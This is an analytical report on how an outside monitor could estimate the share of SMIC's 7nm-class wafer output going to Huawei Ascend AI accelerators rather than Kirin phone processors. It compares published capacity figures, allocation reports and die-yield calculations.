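# Separating AI accelerator output from phone and other chips on shared 7nm production lines in China

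## What is made on SMIC's 7nm lines, and what would a monitor have to count?

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's leading foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Its most advanced lines run three successive processes, N+1, N+2 and N+3, which the industry groups as "7nm-class". The label refers to a generation of transistor density, and no feature on the chips has to measure seven nanometres. Huawei, through its design arm HiSilicon, buys two very different kinds of chip from SMIC. Its Kirin phone processors combine a CPU, graphics, a small AI unit and other functions on one piece of silicon. Its Ascend AI accelerators are built mainly for training or running AI models in data centres.

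US export controls restrict China's access to the best foreign accelerators and the most advanced chipmaking machines, so governments and researchers want to know how many accelerators China can make itself. A production line is usually measured in wafer starts per month, the number of blank silicon wafers that enter it. This figure shows the size of the line but not which chips it makes. A monitor would still have to attribute a number of those wafers to each type of chip, whether the monitor is an export-control agency, an inspectorate under some future agreement or an outside research group.

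### From blank wafer to packaged chip

A design reaches the factory as a mask set, which contains every mask the design needs on a given process. Each mask, also called a reticle, is a patterned plate that carries one layer of the design.

A wafer starts as a bare silicon disc 300 millimetres across. Machines deposit a thin film on it and coat the film with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography machine then projects the mask's pattern onto one exposure field, at most 26 by 33 millimetres, and repeats this field by field until it has covered the wafer. Developer washes away part of the resist, an etching machine removes the film where the resist is gone, and the wafer goes back for its next layer. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, estimate that SMIC's 7nm process has more than 60 lithography layers, about 40 of them critical. They assume one of SMIC's better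 machines can expose about 165 layers an hour. At that rate, a machine doing all 60 layers alone would complete fewer than three wafers an hour.

SMIC has no extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and its deep-ultraviolet machines cannot print the finest lines directly, so it needs extra steps to make them. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut open a Kirin 9030 and reconstructed these steps for the fins, the upright ridges of silicon that carry a transistor's current. The lithography machine prints lines 128 nanometres apart. Other tools coat the sides of each line with a film and then remove the line, leaving two lines of film in its place. A second round turns the two into four and reduces the spacing to 32 nanometres. Deposition and etching tools do most of this work, so they matter as much to a production line's capacity as the lithography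 machines do.

After the last layer is finished, test equipment probes each die, the piece of patterned silicon that will become a chip or part of one, and records which dies work. The share that work is the yield. A saw or laser then cuts the wafer into separate dies. Working dies go straight to packaging or into a die bank, a stock held for later use.

Ahmad and Wagner found that the only silicon in the Kirin 9030's package is the processor and the phone's memory, which is stacked above it. Most leading accelerators need a more elaborate package. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that published a comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's production in 2026, logic dies usually sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on an interposer, a layer of dense wiring that joins them. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished Ascend, so counts of wafers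 and accelerators for the same quarter cover different batches of silicon.

### Why one line can make both

Only the masks contain the chip's design. Wafers travel in batches, typically of 25, and after a lithography machine finishes a batch of phone processors, it can load another mask and settings file and start on a batch of accelerators. Deposition and etching tools use no masks and treat the whole surface of the wafer at once, following a recipe specific to the process. Patel and colleagues point out that SMIC's lithography machines can be used for all its process generations, and that most of the other 7nm tools could plausibly serve a 28nm line.

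But two designs made on the same process do not get exactly the same treatment. Ahmad and Wagner note that the process and its library of standard circuit cells largely fix the lower wiring layers, while the number and spacing of the upper layers vary with the design, sometimes greatly, even between two phone processors. Someone reading the factory's recipes might therefore be able to tell one product from another, but this alone would not show which one was the accelerator.

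Huawei seems to have used this flexibility. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei, China's only real hope for homegrown AI hardware in volume* relays a Reuters report, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the company was prioritizing the Ascend 910B over the Kirin 9000S because the same SMIC factory made both chips and could not make enough of each. If that is right, the split between phone and AI chips is a management decision that can change without any change in the number of wafers.

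### Which chips use which process

| Chip | Main use | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000S, 9010, 9020 | Phones | N+2 |
| Kirin 9030 | Phones | N+3 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | Phones | N+3 for one die, N+2 for the other (unconfirmed by the companies) |
| Ascend 910B | Data-centre AI | N+2 or N+1; accounts differ |
| Ascend 910C | Data-centre AI | SMIC 7nm-class, and dies from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC |
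| Ascend 950PR, 950DT | Data-centre AI | N+3, probably |
| Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese AI chips | Data-centre AI | Unclear |
| Kunpeng 930 | Servers | Reportedly TSMC 5nm, with a SMIC die that may be 14nm |

The phone entries are the most certain because laboratories have bought the phones, sliced open the chips and measured features whose size is set by the manufacturing process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) used this method to show that the Kirin 9030 was made on N+3, which settled months of speculation, and Ahmad and Wagner reached the same answer six months later. The standard circuit cell is 228 nanometres high on N+3, against 252 on N+2, and the finest wires are 19 per cent closer together.

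Accelerators are harder to buy than phones, so the public record of how they are made is less reliable. According to the Reuters account, the Ascend 910B is made on SMIC's second-generation 7nm process, N+2, but a Tom's Hardware article on the chip's internals says SMIC is believed to have used N+1. For the 910C, Notebookcheck describes a teardown that found TSMC dies inside, and reports that Huawei used a shell company to obtain enough of them for nearly three million Ascend chips. The accelerators Huawei builds from that stock use no SMIC logic wafers.

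There is less evidence about other Chinese designers. Ahmad and Wagner name Cambricon and T-Head, Alibaba's chip arm, as likely beneficiaries if SMIC's methods spread, but do not say which process their chips use. They report that SMIC is already licensing N+2 and N+3 to the foundry group Hua Hong at the government's direction, so a process name may soon not identify even the company that made a chip. Huawei's laptop and car processors are also candidates for the same wafers, but its newest server processor may not be. TrendForce's *Huawei's 5nm Kunpeng 930 Leak Raises Big Question* (2025) reports on a teardown in which the computing dies came from TSMC and only a supporting die came from SMIC, possibly on an older 14nm process.

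### Does the process separate AI chips from phone chips?

If the Reuters account of the 910B is correct, SMIC's N+2 process is used for both AI accelerators and other chips. Whether the same is true of N+3 is disputed. If AI accelerators were confined to a process of their own, a monitor could count only the wafers made on that process, such as N+3, and ignore the rest.

Epoch AI states that SMIC makes the computing dies of the Ascend 950 on N+3, the process used for the Kirin 9030. TechInsights judged in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) that N+3 would not be viable for such chips. It reasoned that accelerator dies are much larger than phone dies, and so more likely to contain a fatal defect, and that a new process that relies on deep-ultraviolet machines has many defects to begin with. TechInsights added that China might continue anyway for reasons of national pride.

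Epoch AI places the Ascend 950PR, the first version of the 950, in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, and TrendForce describes a card built on it. By October, Shan and Patel (2026) were benchmarking the chip's arithmetic and memory in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. Huawei had also made the dies smaller than the 910C's, which Epoch AI attributes to the same yield problem that worried TechInsights.

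Huawei has a large AI chip in production that, according to Epoch AI, depends much more heavily on SMIC than its predecessor did. That counts against the more pessimistic reading of TechInsights' forecast but doesn't refute the forecast, because a launch reveals neither the yield nor the process. The process is probably N+3, but measuring a cross-section of a 950 computing die, as was done with the Kirin 9030, would settle which process was used.

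This dispute matters less to a monitor than it seems to, because the accelerator shares a process with a phone chip either way. If SMIC does not make the 950 on N+3, the obvious alternative is N+2, on which it has made three generations of Kirin. The Kirin 9050 Pro, launched in the autumn of 2026, may complicate monitoring further by using both processes. It consists of two dies bonded face to face. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the computing die is on N+3 and the cache die on N+2, but notes that neither company has confirmed this.

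### Four different numbers

Even if a monitor managed to sort the wafers, the question of what share of the output is AI would still have at least four answers, and they can differ greatly.

In an invented example with round figures, a line finishes 1,000 wafers, half with phone processors and half with accelerator dies. Each phone wafer gives 300 working dies and each accelerator wafer gives 60, because the accelerator dies are bigger and fail more often. AI then has 50 per cent of the wafers but only 30,000 of the 180,000 working dies, or 17 per cent. If each accelerator uses two dies and each phone processor uses one, the packaging plant turns out 15,000 accelerators and 150,000 phone processors, and the AI share of finished chips drops to 9 per cent. If each accelerator does 50 times as much AI arithmetic as a phone processor, the accelerators have 83 per cent of the computing power.

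Changes in phone chip design can also shift these shares. IT之家's *华为首款"韬定律逻辑折叠"芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese news report on the first published photographs of the Kirin 9050 Pro's silicon, gives the phone processor's two dies identical dimensions. The previous generation used one die, so the number of phone dies would double if sales held steady.

Of the four numbers, a limit on AI chip production ultimately needs computing power, since that is what it is meant to limit. Counting accelerators is simpler but can mislead badly. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend units against 5.9 million Nvidia chips, about a quarter as many. Converted by rated arithmetic performance into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2022, the same output comes to 880,000 against 23 million, which is less than 4 per cent. A cap on units would also become looser as chips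 improve. Huawei's roadmap doubles performance per chip in each of the two generations after the 950, so a producer could stay under a fixed number of accelerators until 2028 and still make four times the computing power. Epoch AI expects most of the gain per chip to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

But nobody can read computing power off a wafer. What a monitor can hope to attribute at the foundry is the number of finished wafers that carry accelerator dies, sorted by design and by period. The rest is a chain of multiplications for each design:

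*computing power = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per accelerator × share of packages that work × computing power per accelerator*

The first factor is the wafer count, and any error in it carries directly into the result. The estimate must then be adjusted for dies added to or taken from a die bank, and for dies from other foundries, such as the TSMC stock. The last factor, performance, can't be fully captured by a single number either. Huawei uses the same computing die in the 950PR and the 950DT, but by Epoch AI's figures the 950DT has two and a half times the memory bandwidth, which matters a great deal for some AI work and isn't reflected in measures of arithmetic performance.

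A monitor would also have to define "accelerator". Including every chip with AI circuits would be too broad, because phone chips such as the Kirin 9030, which has three AI cores, would qualify. "Built mainly for data-centre AI" covers an Ascend 950 but is harder to apply to some other chips. Graphics processors do much the same arithmetic, and a company can sell one die in both gaming and server cards, as Nvidia did with the die in its RTX 4090 and L40. Driver-assistance chips also run AI models, but in cars rather than data centres. The definition would also have to cover supporting dies. Epoch AI describes a purported image of the 950PR as showing what appear to be separate input-output dies beside the two computing dies. Those dies are part of the accelerator but do none of its AI arithmetic, so a monitor could reasonably count their wafers or leave them out. It would have to decide before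 counting starts, because a producer subject to a limit would otherwise push for whichever count helped it comply.

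## How much 7nm capacity is there, and who is said to receive it?

Any attribution of 7nm output has to start from total capacity, which SMIC does not publish for its 7nm-class lines. The company does report its combined capacity across all processes, which TrendForce's *China’s Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026) gives as 1.1 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. That equals about 490,000 of the 12-inch wafers used for 7nm chips, which have 2.25 times the area. Public estimates of 7nm capacity range from 4 to 14 per cent of this total.

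SMIC's revenue figures do not help much either. Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026) divides revenue for the same quarter into consumer electronics (44 per cent), smartphones (17), industrial and automotive (17), computers and tablets (16), and connected devices and wearables (7). None of these categories is for data centres, so income from Ascend wafers is presumably counted in one of them, but an outsider can't tell which.

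"AI demand" at SMIC's results briefings does not necessarily mean demand for accelerators. In November 2026 co-CEO Zhao Haijun credited AI-related chips for record revenue, but the examples reported in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) are power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. Servers need many of these chips, and SMIC can make many of them on processes much older than 7nm.

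### The published figures

Outsiders have published at least seven sets of figures, and the evidence behind them is uneven. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast SMIC's capacity and describe their numbers as conservative. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* relies on unnamed people who know about the national programme, and TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) dates that story to February 2026. Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026) carries a Reuters report on the foundry group Hua Hong that also relies on unnamed people.

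Three more figures are second-hand. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports a target that industry sources gave to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Shilov, in *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years*, quotes a client note from the bank UBS. Zafar, in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, reports a forecast from Morgan Stanley. The weakest source is *华为43%，寒武11%* ("Huawei 43%, Cambricon 11%"), a July 2026 article by an outside contributor to the Chinese technology site TMTPost. It gives no source for its capacity figures.

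| Wafers per month | Date | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (target) | End of 2025 | SMIC, 7nm | Wccftech, from CSIS |
| 45,000, then 60,000, then 80,000 | End of 2025, 2026, 2027 | SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below | Patel and colleagues |
| Under 20,000 | February 2026 | All China's output of "relatively advanced" chips | Nikkei Asia |
| 100,000 (target) | 2027 or early 2028 | The same | Nikkei Asia |
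| 70,000 (target) | End of 2026 | SMIC's N+2 process | TMTPost |
| A few thousand (plan) | End of 2026 | Hua Hong, 7nm | Dawn, from Reuters |
| 30,000–50,000, then 50,000–60,000, then 150,000–160,000 (target) | 2025, 2026, end of 2027 | China's "advanced" fabs; either total capacity or additions to it | Shilov, from UBS |
| 18,000 at best | 2027 | SMIC wafers carrying AI chips | Zafar, from Morgan Stanley |

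### Why the figures differ

Some of these numbers only seem to conflict. Shilov takes the UBS figures to cover every process from the 22nm and 28nm generation down, which would include much more than 7nm. The bank's note also speaks of "combined capacity expansion", so its figures for 2025 and 2026 may be additions to capacity, not totals. If they are totals, China would have to go from 50,000–60,000 wafers a month to 150,000 or more within a year to meet the 2027 target. The target is easier to believe if they are additions, because the two years would together add 80,000 to 110,000 wafers a month. Either way, the figures can't be compared with a count of 7nm wafers.

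Three other entries are targets for SMIC or for the country, and a target is weak evidence of what a factory later achieves.

Nikkei Asia's figure of under 20,000 wafers conflicts with the 45,000 that Patel and colleagues give for a date about two months earlier. The conflict is worse because Nikkei Asia's figure covers all of China, while the other covers SMIC alone. Nikkei Asia also doesn't state the period its figure covers, although Shilov treats it as monthly.

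The two estimates may differ because Nikkei Asia's sources were describing output, the wafers a line finishes, while Patel and colleagues estimate capacity, the wafers its equipment could process. TrendForce reports that SMIC used 93.7 per cent of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and wants to keep about 5 per cent free for research and development. The unused 6.3 per cent equals some 31,000 12-inch wafers a month, more than the gap of about 25,000 between the two estimates. Both figures could be right if most of SMIC's idle equipment were on its newest lines, where engineers were still getting the process to work. That is an extreme assumption, and nobody has published evidence for it.

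Capacity also depends on which process the machines run. Epoch AI notes that more complex patterning lowers throughput, so machines that could finish 45,000 N+2 wafers a month would probably finish fewer N+3 wafers, which have finer wiring. Any capacity figure for "7nm and below" therefore assumes a mix of processes, and published figures rarely come with that mix specified.

The public record supports only a rough estimate of 7nm capacity at the start of 2026, between about 20,000 and 45,000 wafers a month. If 10,000 of those wafers carried AI dies, the AI share would be 50 per cent at the low end of the range and 22 per cent at the high end.

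This uncertainty also affects the debate over what limits China's accelerator production. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have more than enough capacity by the end of 2025, leaving high-bandwidth memory as the constraint, and Epoch AI also treats memory as Huawei's main limit in 2026. Nikkei Asia instead describes a shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity as a key bottleneck, as do Liang and Li (2026) in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, a commentary in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES. The two views come with different estimates of total capacity. Patel and colleagues' baseline forecast for Ascend requires up to 20,000 SMIC wafers a month, which is a third of the capacity they expect for 2026 but more than Nikkei Asia's figure for the whole country's output.

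Both may be partly true, since Huawei could be short of memory while smaller designers, which have lower priority, are short of wafers.

### How much goes to AI chips?

Patel and colleagues state that a "relatively low percentage" of SMIC's capacity went to Ascend dies in September 2025. They attribute this to poor yields on the 7nm-class processes, especially for large dies, which meant that small phone processors made better business sense. They do not give the exact percentage, but they add that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity.

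This is hard to reconcile with the earlier Reuters report that Huawei was putting the Ascend 910B ahead of its Kirin phone processor. Both could be true if Huawei gave accelerators priority when the two chips competed for capacity but still used most of its wafers for phones. The policy may also have changed between the reports. Huawei was also still using its stock of TSMC dies, so it would have needed SMIC's wafers less urgently for AI. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by about the middle of 2026, so a low AI share in 2025 is poor evidence for a low share now.

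They also thought the split between Kirin and Ascend could change quickly. Other Chinese phone makers, such as Oppo and Xiaomi, can still have processors made at TSMC, so China would not run out of phones if Huawei cut back on Kirin and gave the wafers to Ascend. Huawei's phone business would suffer, however, and Huawei was still launching new Kirin processors in the autumn of 2026.

Morgan Stanley's forecast is the only figure in the table that gives wafers by product. The bank, which had just halved its revenue forecast for Chinese AI processors because of low yields, expects SMIC to produce at most 18,000 wafers of AI chips a month by 2027. Patel and colleagues expect a total of 80,000 wafers a month that year, so the AI share would be at most 22.5 per cent. That percentage deserves little weight because it combines forecasts from two firms that may not agree about SMIC's total.

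### The claim that Huawei has 43 per cent

Unlike the other sources, TMTPost breaks down N+2 capacity by customer. It reports that Huawei receives 43 per cent, or 15,000 wafers a month, under a five-year contract. Cambricon has 9 to 11 per cent, or 3,000 to 4,000 wafers, and Alibaba's T-Head has 5 to 8 per cent.

The article's percentages do not match its total of 70,000 wafers. It gives 15,000 wafers as 43 per cent, but 15,000 is only 21 per cent of 70,000. A 43 per cent share implies a total of about 35,000, which also fits Cambricon's wafers and percentages. Perhaps the shares describe capacity at the time of writing and the 70,000 is the goal for December. A rise from 35,000 to 70,000 would match a Financial Times report, which TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025) summarizes, that SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity in 2026. But SMIC would need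 to add about 8,750 wafers of monthly capacity every quarter. In the second quarter of 2026 it added 8,000 12-inch wafers of capacity across all its processes, so it would have had to devote its entire expansion to N+2 or convert older lines.

Other figures in the article are harder to reconcile. One passage gives Cambricon's share as 14 per cent, while another credits the company with a further 30,000 wafers a month on a "7nm+" process, twice Huawei's total allotment. Since 30,000 is 43 per cent of 70,000, the article may have attributed a Huawei figure to Cambricon. It also converts all 70,000 wafers into AI chips, 2.6 million a year, while stating that SMIC makes every Kirin phone processor. That would leave no N+2 wafers for the phones. The conversion also implies about three chips per wafer, which is implausibly few.

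Liang and Li's commentary appeared four days later and also gives 15 as the number of competing chipmakers, so the two may share a source. It supports the claim that chipmakers are queuing for SMIC's lines but does not confirm the percentages. The 43 per cent figure is worth following up, but it shouldn't be used in calculations until someone with better access confirms it.

The evidence that Cambricon is competing for this capacity is firmer. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that the company wanted to more than triple its output in a year. According to TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025), competition for N+2 capacity could sharply limit that plan, which suggests that Cambricon's chips are made on the same process as several generations of Kirin.

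### A customer's share is not a product's share

Even a reliable figure for Huawei's 7nm wafers would not show how many carry AI accelerators. Ahmad and Wagner note that HiSilicon designs server processors and chips for network switches and routers, as well as phone processors and AI accelerators. If Huawei receives 15,000 wafers a month, the number carrying Ascend dies could in principle be anything from none to 15,000.

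As an illustration using TMTPost's figures, suppose that the total is 35,000 wafers and that all 3,500 of Cambricon's wafers carry AI dies. AI dies for Cambricon and Huawei would then take up between 10 and 53 per cent of the total, depending on how many of Huawei's wafers carry them. AI dies for other customers would raise that share.

Some of Huawei's products may use little or none of SMIC's 7nm capacity. TSMC supplied the computing dies for Huawei's newest server processor, and Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC also makes, through shell companies, the switch chips that link the 384 Ascends in Huawei's CloudMatrix computing system. If so, Huawei can use more of its SMIC wafers for phones and accelerators. TMTPost, however, says that SMIC makes all of Huawei's server processors.

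Like Huawei, Hygon makes both AI chips and other products. It sells processors for ordinary servers, and Nikkei Asia puts its AI chip revenue at 2.74 billion yuan for the first three quarters of 2025. Specialists such as Cambricon are much easier to classify, since nearly every advanced wafer they order is likely to be for AI. A monitor with a list of customers could therefore assign the specialists' wafers with some confidence, but the largest uncertainty would still be how Huawei, the largest customer, divides its wafers between AI and other chips.

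### Government allocation

In a November 2025 article reprinted on Magzter, the Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing had begun to intervene in how SMIC's output was distributed, trying to give Huawei priority because advanced chips were so scarce. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* describes the policy as rationing.

Two people told Nikkei Asia that central and local governments had helped decide how much capacity each chip developer receives. Huawei has the most support, followed by Cambricon, T-Head and the server company Sugon, then other AI designers such as Moore Threads and MetaX. TMTPost says that local governments that invested in SMIC's plants gain an informal quota there for favoured companies, and cites Cambricon's ties to Beijing as an example. This claim is plausible, but it is as weakly sourced as the rest of the TMTPost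 article.

Ma reports that Zhao publicly said SMIC had adjusted its capacity allocation to meet demand from Chinese customers, which had grown faster than demand overall. Zhao was speaking about all of SMIC's business, so the remark neither confirms nor contradicts the reports of government control over the 7nm lines.

Two news organizations, each citing its own unnamed sources, reported official involvement within about three months of each other, so that claim is better supported than any of the percentages. Officials can hardly ration wafers without a record of how many each designer requested and received, so there should be a table of capacity by customer at SMIC, and probably in a ministry or city government as well.

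It is less certain whether the officials' table also separates products. If the purpose is to relieve a shortage of AI chips, an allocation to Huawei as a whole may not achieve this, because Huawei could use the capacity for phone chips. The authorities might set separate amounts for Ascend and Kirin, or they might leave the choice to the company. The press reports do not cover this. Either way, SMIC must know how its output is split between the two, since it cannot process a batch without knowing which design to print.

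### Production beyond SMIC

Until recently, SMIC produced all of China's 7nm-class chips, but that is changing. Dawn reports that Huali Microelectronics, Hua Hong's contract chipmaking business, began developing a 7nm process in 2025 at its Fab 6 in Shanghai, a plant that makes 22nm and 28nm chips. Three of the people who spoke to Reuters said Huawei collaborated on the technology. Biren, a Chinese designer of graphics processors, was using the line for tape-out, when a design becomes a physical prototype.

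A few thousand wafers a month from Hua Hong would be a small addition to SMIC's capacity, but a disproportionate share of them might carry AI dies. The German outlet heise speculates in *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* that Hua Hong could concentrate on accelerators, where high manufacturing costs matter less than in phones. The only customer named so far is consistent with this.

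Plants linked to Huawei could matter far more. According to the Financial Times report that TrendForce summarized in August 2025, a fab dedicated to Huawei's AI chips was due to start production by the end of 2025, with two more plants to follow in 2026. At full capacity, the three together might produce more than SMIC then did on comparable lines. It is unclear whether they have kept to that schedule. In February 2026, Nikkei Asia still described Huawei-linked chipmakers in southern China as "gearing up". One of them, PengXinWei, served as a base for research and pilot production, and another, Dongguan Guangmao Technologies, was aiming for chips more advanced than 10nm.

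Ownership of these plants is disputed. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns some of them and runs them with its own employees. They estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Huawei told the Financial Times that it had no plans to build a fab. It also denies a more recent claim, repeated in *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026), that it effectively controls at least 11 fabs. That claim centres on memory production, so even if it is true, it would not mean that all 11 make accelerator dies.

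A plant's stated purpose isn't reliable either. Wccftech reports that, according to CSIS's industry sources, two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, legally bought the kind of equipment SMIC needs after assuring American suppliers that they would use it only for chips less advanced than 14nm.

If a fab made only Ascend dies, a monitor that knew about the plant could count its wafers without sorting them. Wafers from SMIC's mixed lines would still have to be attributed to particular chips. Patel and colleagues expect that as Huawei moves production to its own fabs, the SMIC capacity it frees can go to other chips, including Cambricon's. Huawei's share of SMIC's capacity could then fall while the AI share stayed the same or rose.

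## Can outsiders calculate the split from die sizes, yields and phone sales?

SMIC does not publish how its wafers divide between Ascend and Kirin, so outsiders must estimate it from other figures. They can start from the number of accelerators Huawei builds and work back to the wafers needed. Or they can start from total 7nm capacity, subtract the wafers used for phone processors, and treat the rest as a ceiling on AI production. Both methods depend on how many working dies SMIC gets from each wafer.

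### Working dies per wafer

A common approximation for the number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer is

*dies per wafer ≈ π × (d ÷ 2)² ÷ A − π × d ÷ √(2 × A)*

where d is the wafer's diameter, 300 millimetres, and A is the area of one die in square millimetres. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second takes away the incomplete dies around the edge. The formula leaves out the lanes where the saw cuts and the unusable rim of the wafer, so the true count is slightly lower.

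Some of the whole dies will have fatal defects. If defects land at random with an average density of D per square centimetre, a die of A square centimetres has D × A of them on average. The chance that it has none is

*yield = e^(−D × A)*

Ahmad and Wagner put the Kirin 9030 at about 140 square millimetres. Epoch AI gives about 400 square millimetres for each of the two computing dies in an Ascend 950 and about 665 for each of the two in a 910C. The 910C figure matches the measured size of the 910B's die reported by Tom's Hardware, 21.32 by 31.22 millimetres. The table applies both formulas at two illustrative defect densities.

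| Die | Area (mm²) | Whole dies per wafer | Good dies at 0.1 defects per cm² | Good dies at 0.3 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 | 140 | 450 | 390 | 295 |
| Ascend 950 computing die | 400 | 143 | 96 | 43 |
| Ascend 910C die | 665 | 80 | 41 | 11 |

Yield falls exponentially with die area, so an error in the assumed defect density changes the AI chip count far more than the phone chip count. Raising the density from 0.1 to 0.3 defects per square centimetre cuts the number of good Kirin dies by about a quarter, good 950 dies by more than half, and good 910C dies by almost three quarters. Even an outsider who knew that exactly 1,000 wafers carried 910C dies could not tell whether SMIC got 41,000 working dies from them or 11,000.

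The yield formula also underestimates the yield of big dies, because real defects tend to cluster, and several defects on one die spoil only that die. A standard correction with moderate clustering (a clustering parameter of 2) raises the 910C's count at the higher defect density from 11 to 20, but the Kirin's only from 295 to 306. The choice of formula therefore matters much more for accelerators than for phone chips.

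### Selling dies that partly work

An AI die repeats the same core many times, so a manufacturer can switch off a defective core and sell the die as a slower chip. The 910B's die appears to have 25 AI cores, according to Tom's Hardware.

Suppose, for illustration, that the cores cover half of the 665 square millimetres and that Huawei accepts dies with up to five cores switched off. Nearly every die with no defects in the other half can then be sold. Saleable dies per wafer rise from 41 to 58 at the lower defect density and from 11 to 30 at the higher one. The gap between the two cases shrinks from almost fourfold to about twofold.

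This makes the estimate less sensitive to defect density, but it adds another unknown. In the worse case, an outsider who ignored the practice would miss nearly two thirds of the saleable dies. Allowing for it also means crediting each die with less computing power.

### What yields have people reported?

CSIS's industry sources put SMIC's 7nm yield at 20 per cent for fully functional chips, according to Wccftech. This is the only reported yield figure here, and it dates from when SMIC was still aiming for 50,000 7nm wafers a month by the end of 2025.

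A yield without a die size means very little. If 20 per cent described a die as small as the Kirin's, the defect density would be about 1.15, and SMIC would get roughly one working 910C die from every 26 wafers. But the article's own arithmetic shows that the figure refers to Ascend dies. It converts 50,000 wafers at 20 per cent into 400,000 Ascend 910Cs a month. With 80 dies on a wafer, 50,000 wafers give 800,000 good dies, which is enough for 400,000 pairs. (That total gives every wafer to Ascend and ignores packaging losses. The same sources told CSIS that only about 75 per cent of 910Cs survived packaging, which would cut it to 300,000.)

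A 20 per cent yield on a 665-square-millimetre die implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. Epoch AI assumes a 70 per cent yield for the 137-square-millimetre Kirin 9020 and calculates that an 800-square-millimetre die would then yield 12 per cent, implying a similar density of 0.26. The agreement is encouraging but doesn't confirm CSIS's 20 per cent figure, because Epoch AI chose 70 per cent to illustrate a point about stacking dies.

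Applying 0.24 to the Ascend 950 is also risky, because the figure could be too high or too low. It is older than the 950, and SMIC has had time since then to reduce defects on N+2. But if the 950 is on N+3, it uses a newer process, and TechInsights expected that process to have low yields on large dies.

### A million dies from a single-digit share?

These numbers can be used to check the claim by Patel and colleagues that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity. They estimate that capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, or 540,000 a year, and 9 per cent of that is 48,600 wafers. To make a million dies from those wafers, SMIC would need about 21 good dies from each, a yield of 26 per cent.

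At the reported 20 per cent yield, a wafer gives 16 good dies, so a million dies take 62,500 wafers. That is 11.6 per cent of 540,000 wafers a year, so the claim narrowly fails. It holds at the 60,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues expect for 2026, when the share falls to 8.7 per cent. It also holds easily for the 950, whose smaller die would need about 4 per cent of end-2025 capacity even at 0.3 defects per square centimetre. But if total capacity is only the 20,000 wafers a month implied by Nikkei Asia, a million 910C dies would take 26 per cent.

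The claim is therefore reasonable if their capacity figure is right. But it refers to dies, and a million dies make only 500,000 two-die accelerators, or 375,000 after packaging losses at the CSIS rate.

Other numbers in the same report are less consistent. It says that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions" of Ascend dies per month, but 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million 910C dies even if every one works. "Per year" would make sense. The report also forecasts that SMIC will produce enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs, which have two dies each, and almost half a million 910Bs, which have one. At 16 good dies per wafer, those roughly 2.5 million dies would take 156,000 wafers, or 29 per cent of a year's output at the end-2025 rate. A single-digit share would require a yield of about 64 per cent. Perhaps the total includes dies from TSMC, although the report attributes it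 to SMIC. Otherwise, it is hard to reconcile with a "relatively low percentage" of capacity.

### From accelerators back to wafers

Epoch AI's median estimate of 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026 consists of 750,000 950PRs, 320,000 950DTs and 430,000 910Cs. The two versions of the 950 use the same computing die, with two in each package, so together they need 2.14 million working dies. If a quarter of packages fail, as CSIS's sources reported for the 910C, Huawei needs about 2.85 million. That takes 30,000 to 66,000 wafers a year, or 2,500 to 5,500 a month, depending on which of the two defect densities applies.

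Wafer use is harder to estimate for the 910Cs because Huawei entered the year with dies already in stock, many of them from TSMC. The 910Cs need about 1.15 million dies after the same allowance for packaging. They use no new SMIC wafers if the stock covers all of them, and between 2,300 and 8,700 a month if it covers none. In the worst case, the 910C would account for 29 per cent of the accelerators and about 60 per cent of the wafers.

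| | Wafers per month at 0.1 defects per cm² | Wafers per month at 0.3 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Stock supplies all 910C dies | 2,500 | 5,500 |
| SMIC makes all 910C dies new | 4,800 | 14,200 |

Against a capacity of 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month, Huawei's accelerators could take anything from about 5 per cent to 71 per cent.

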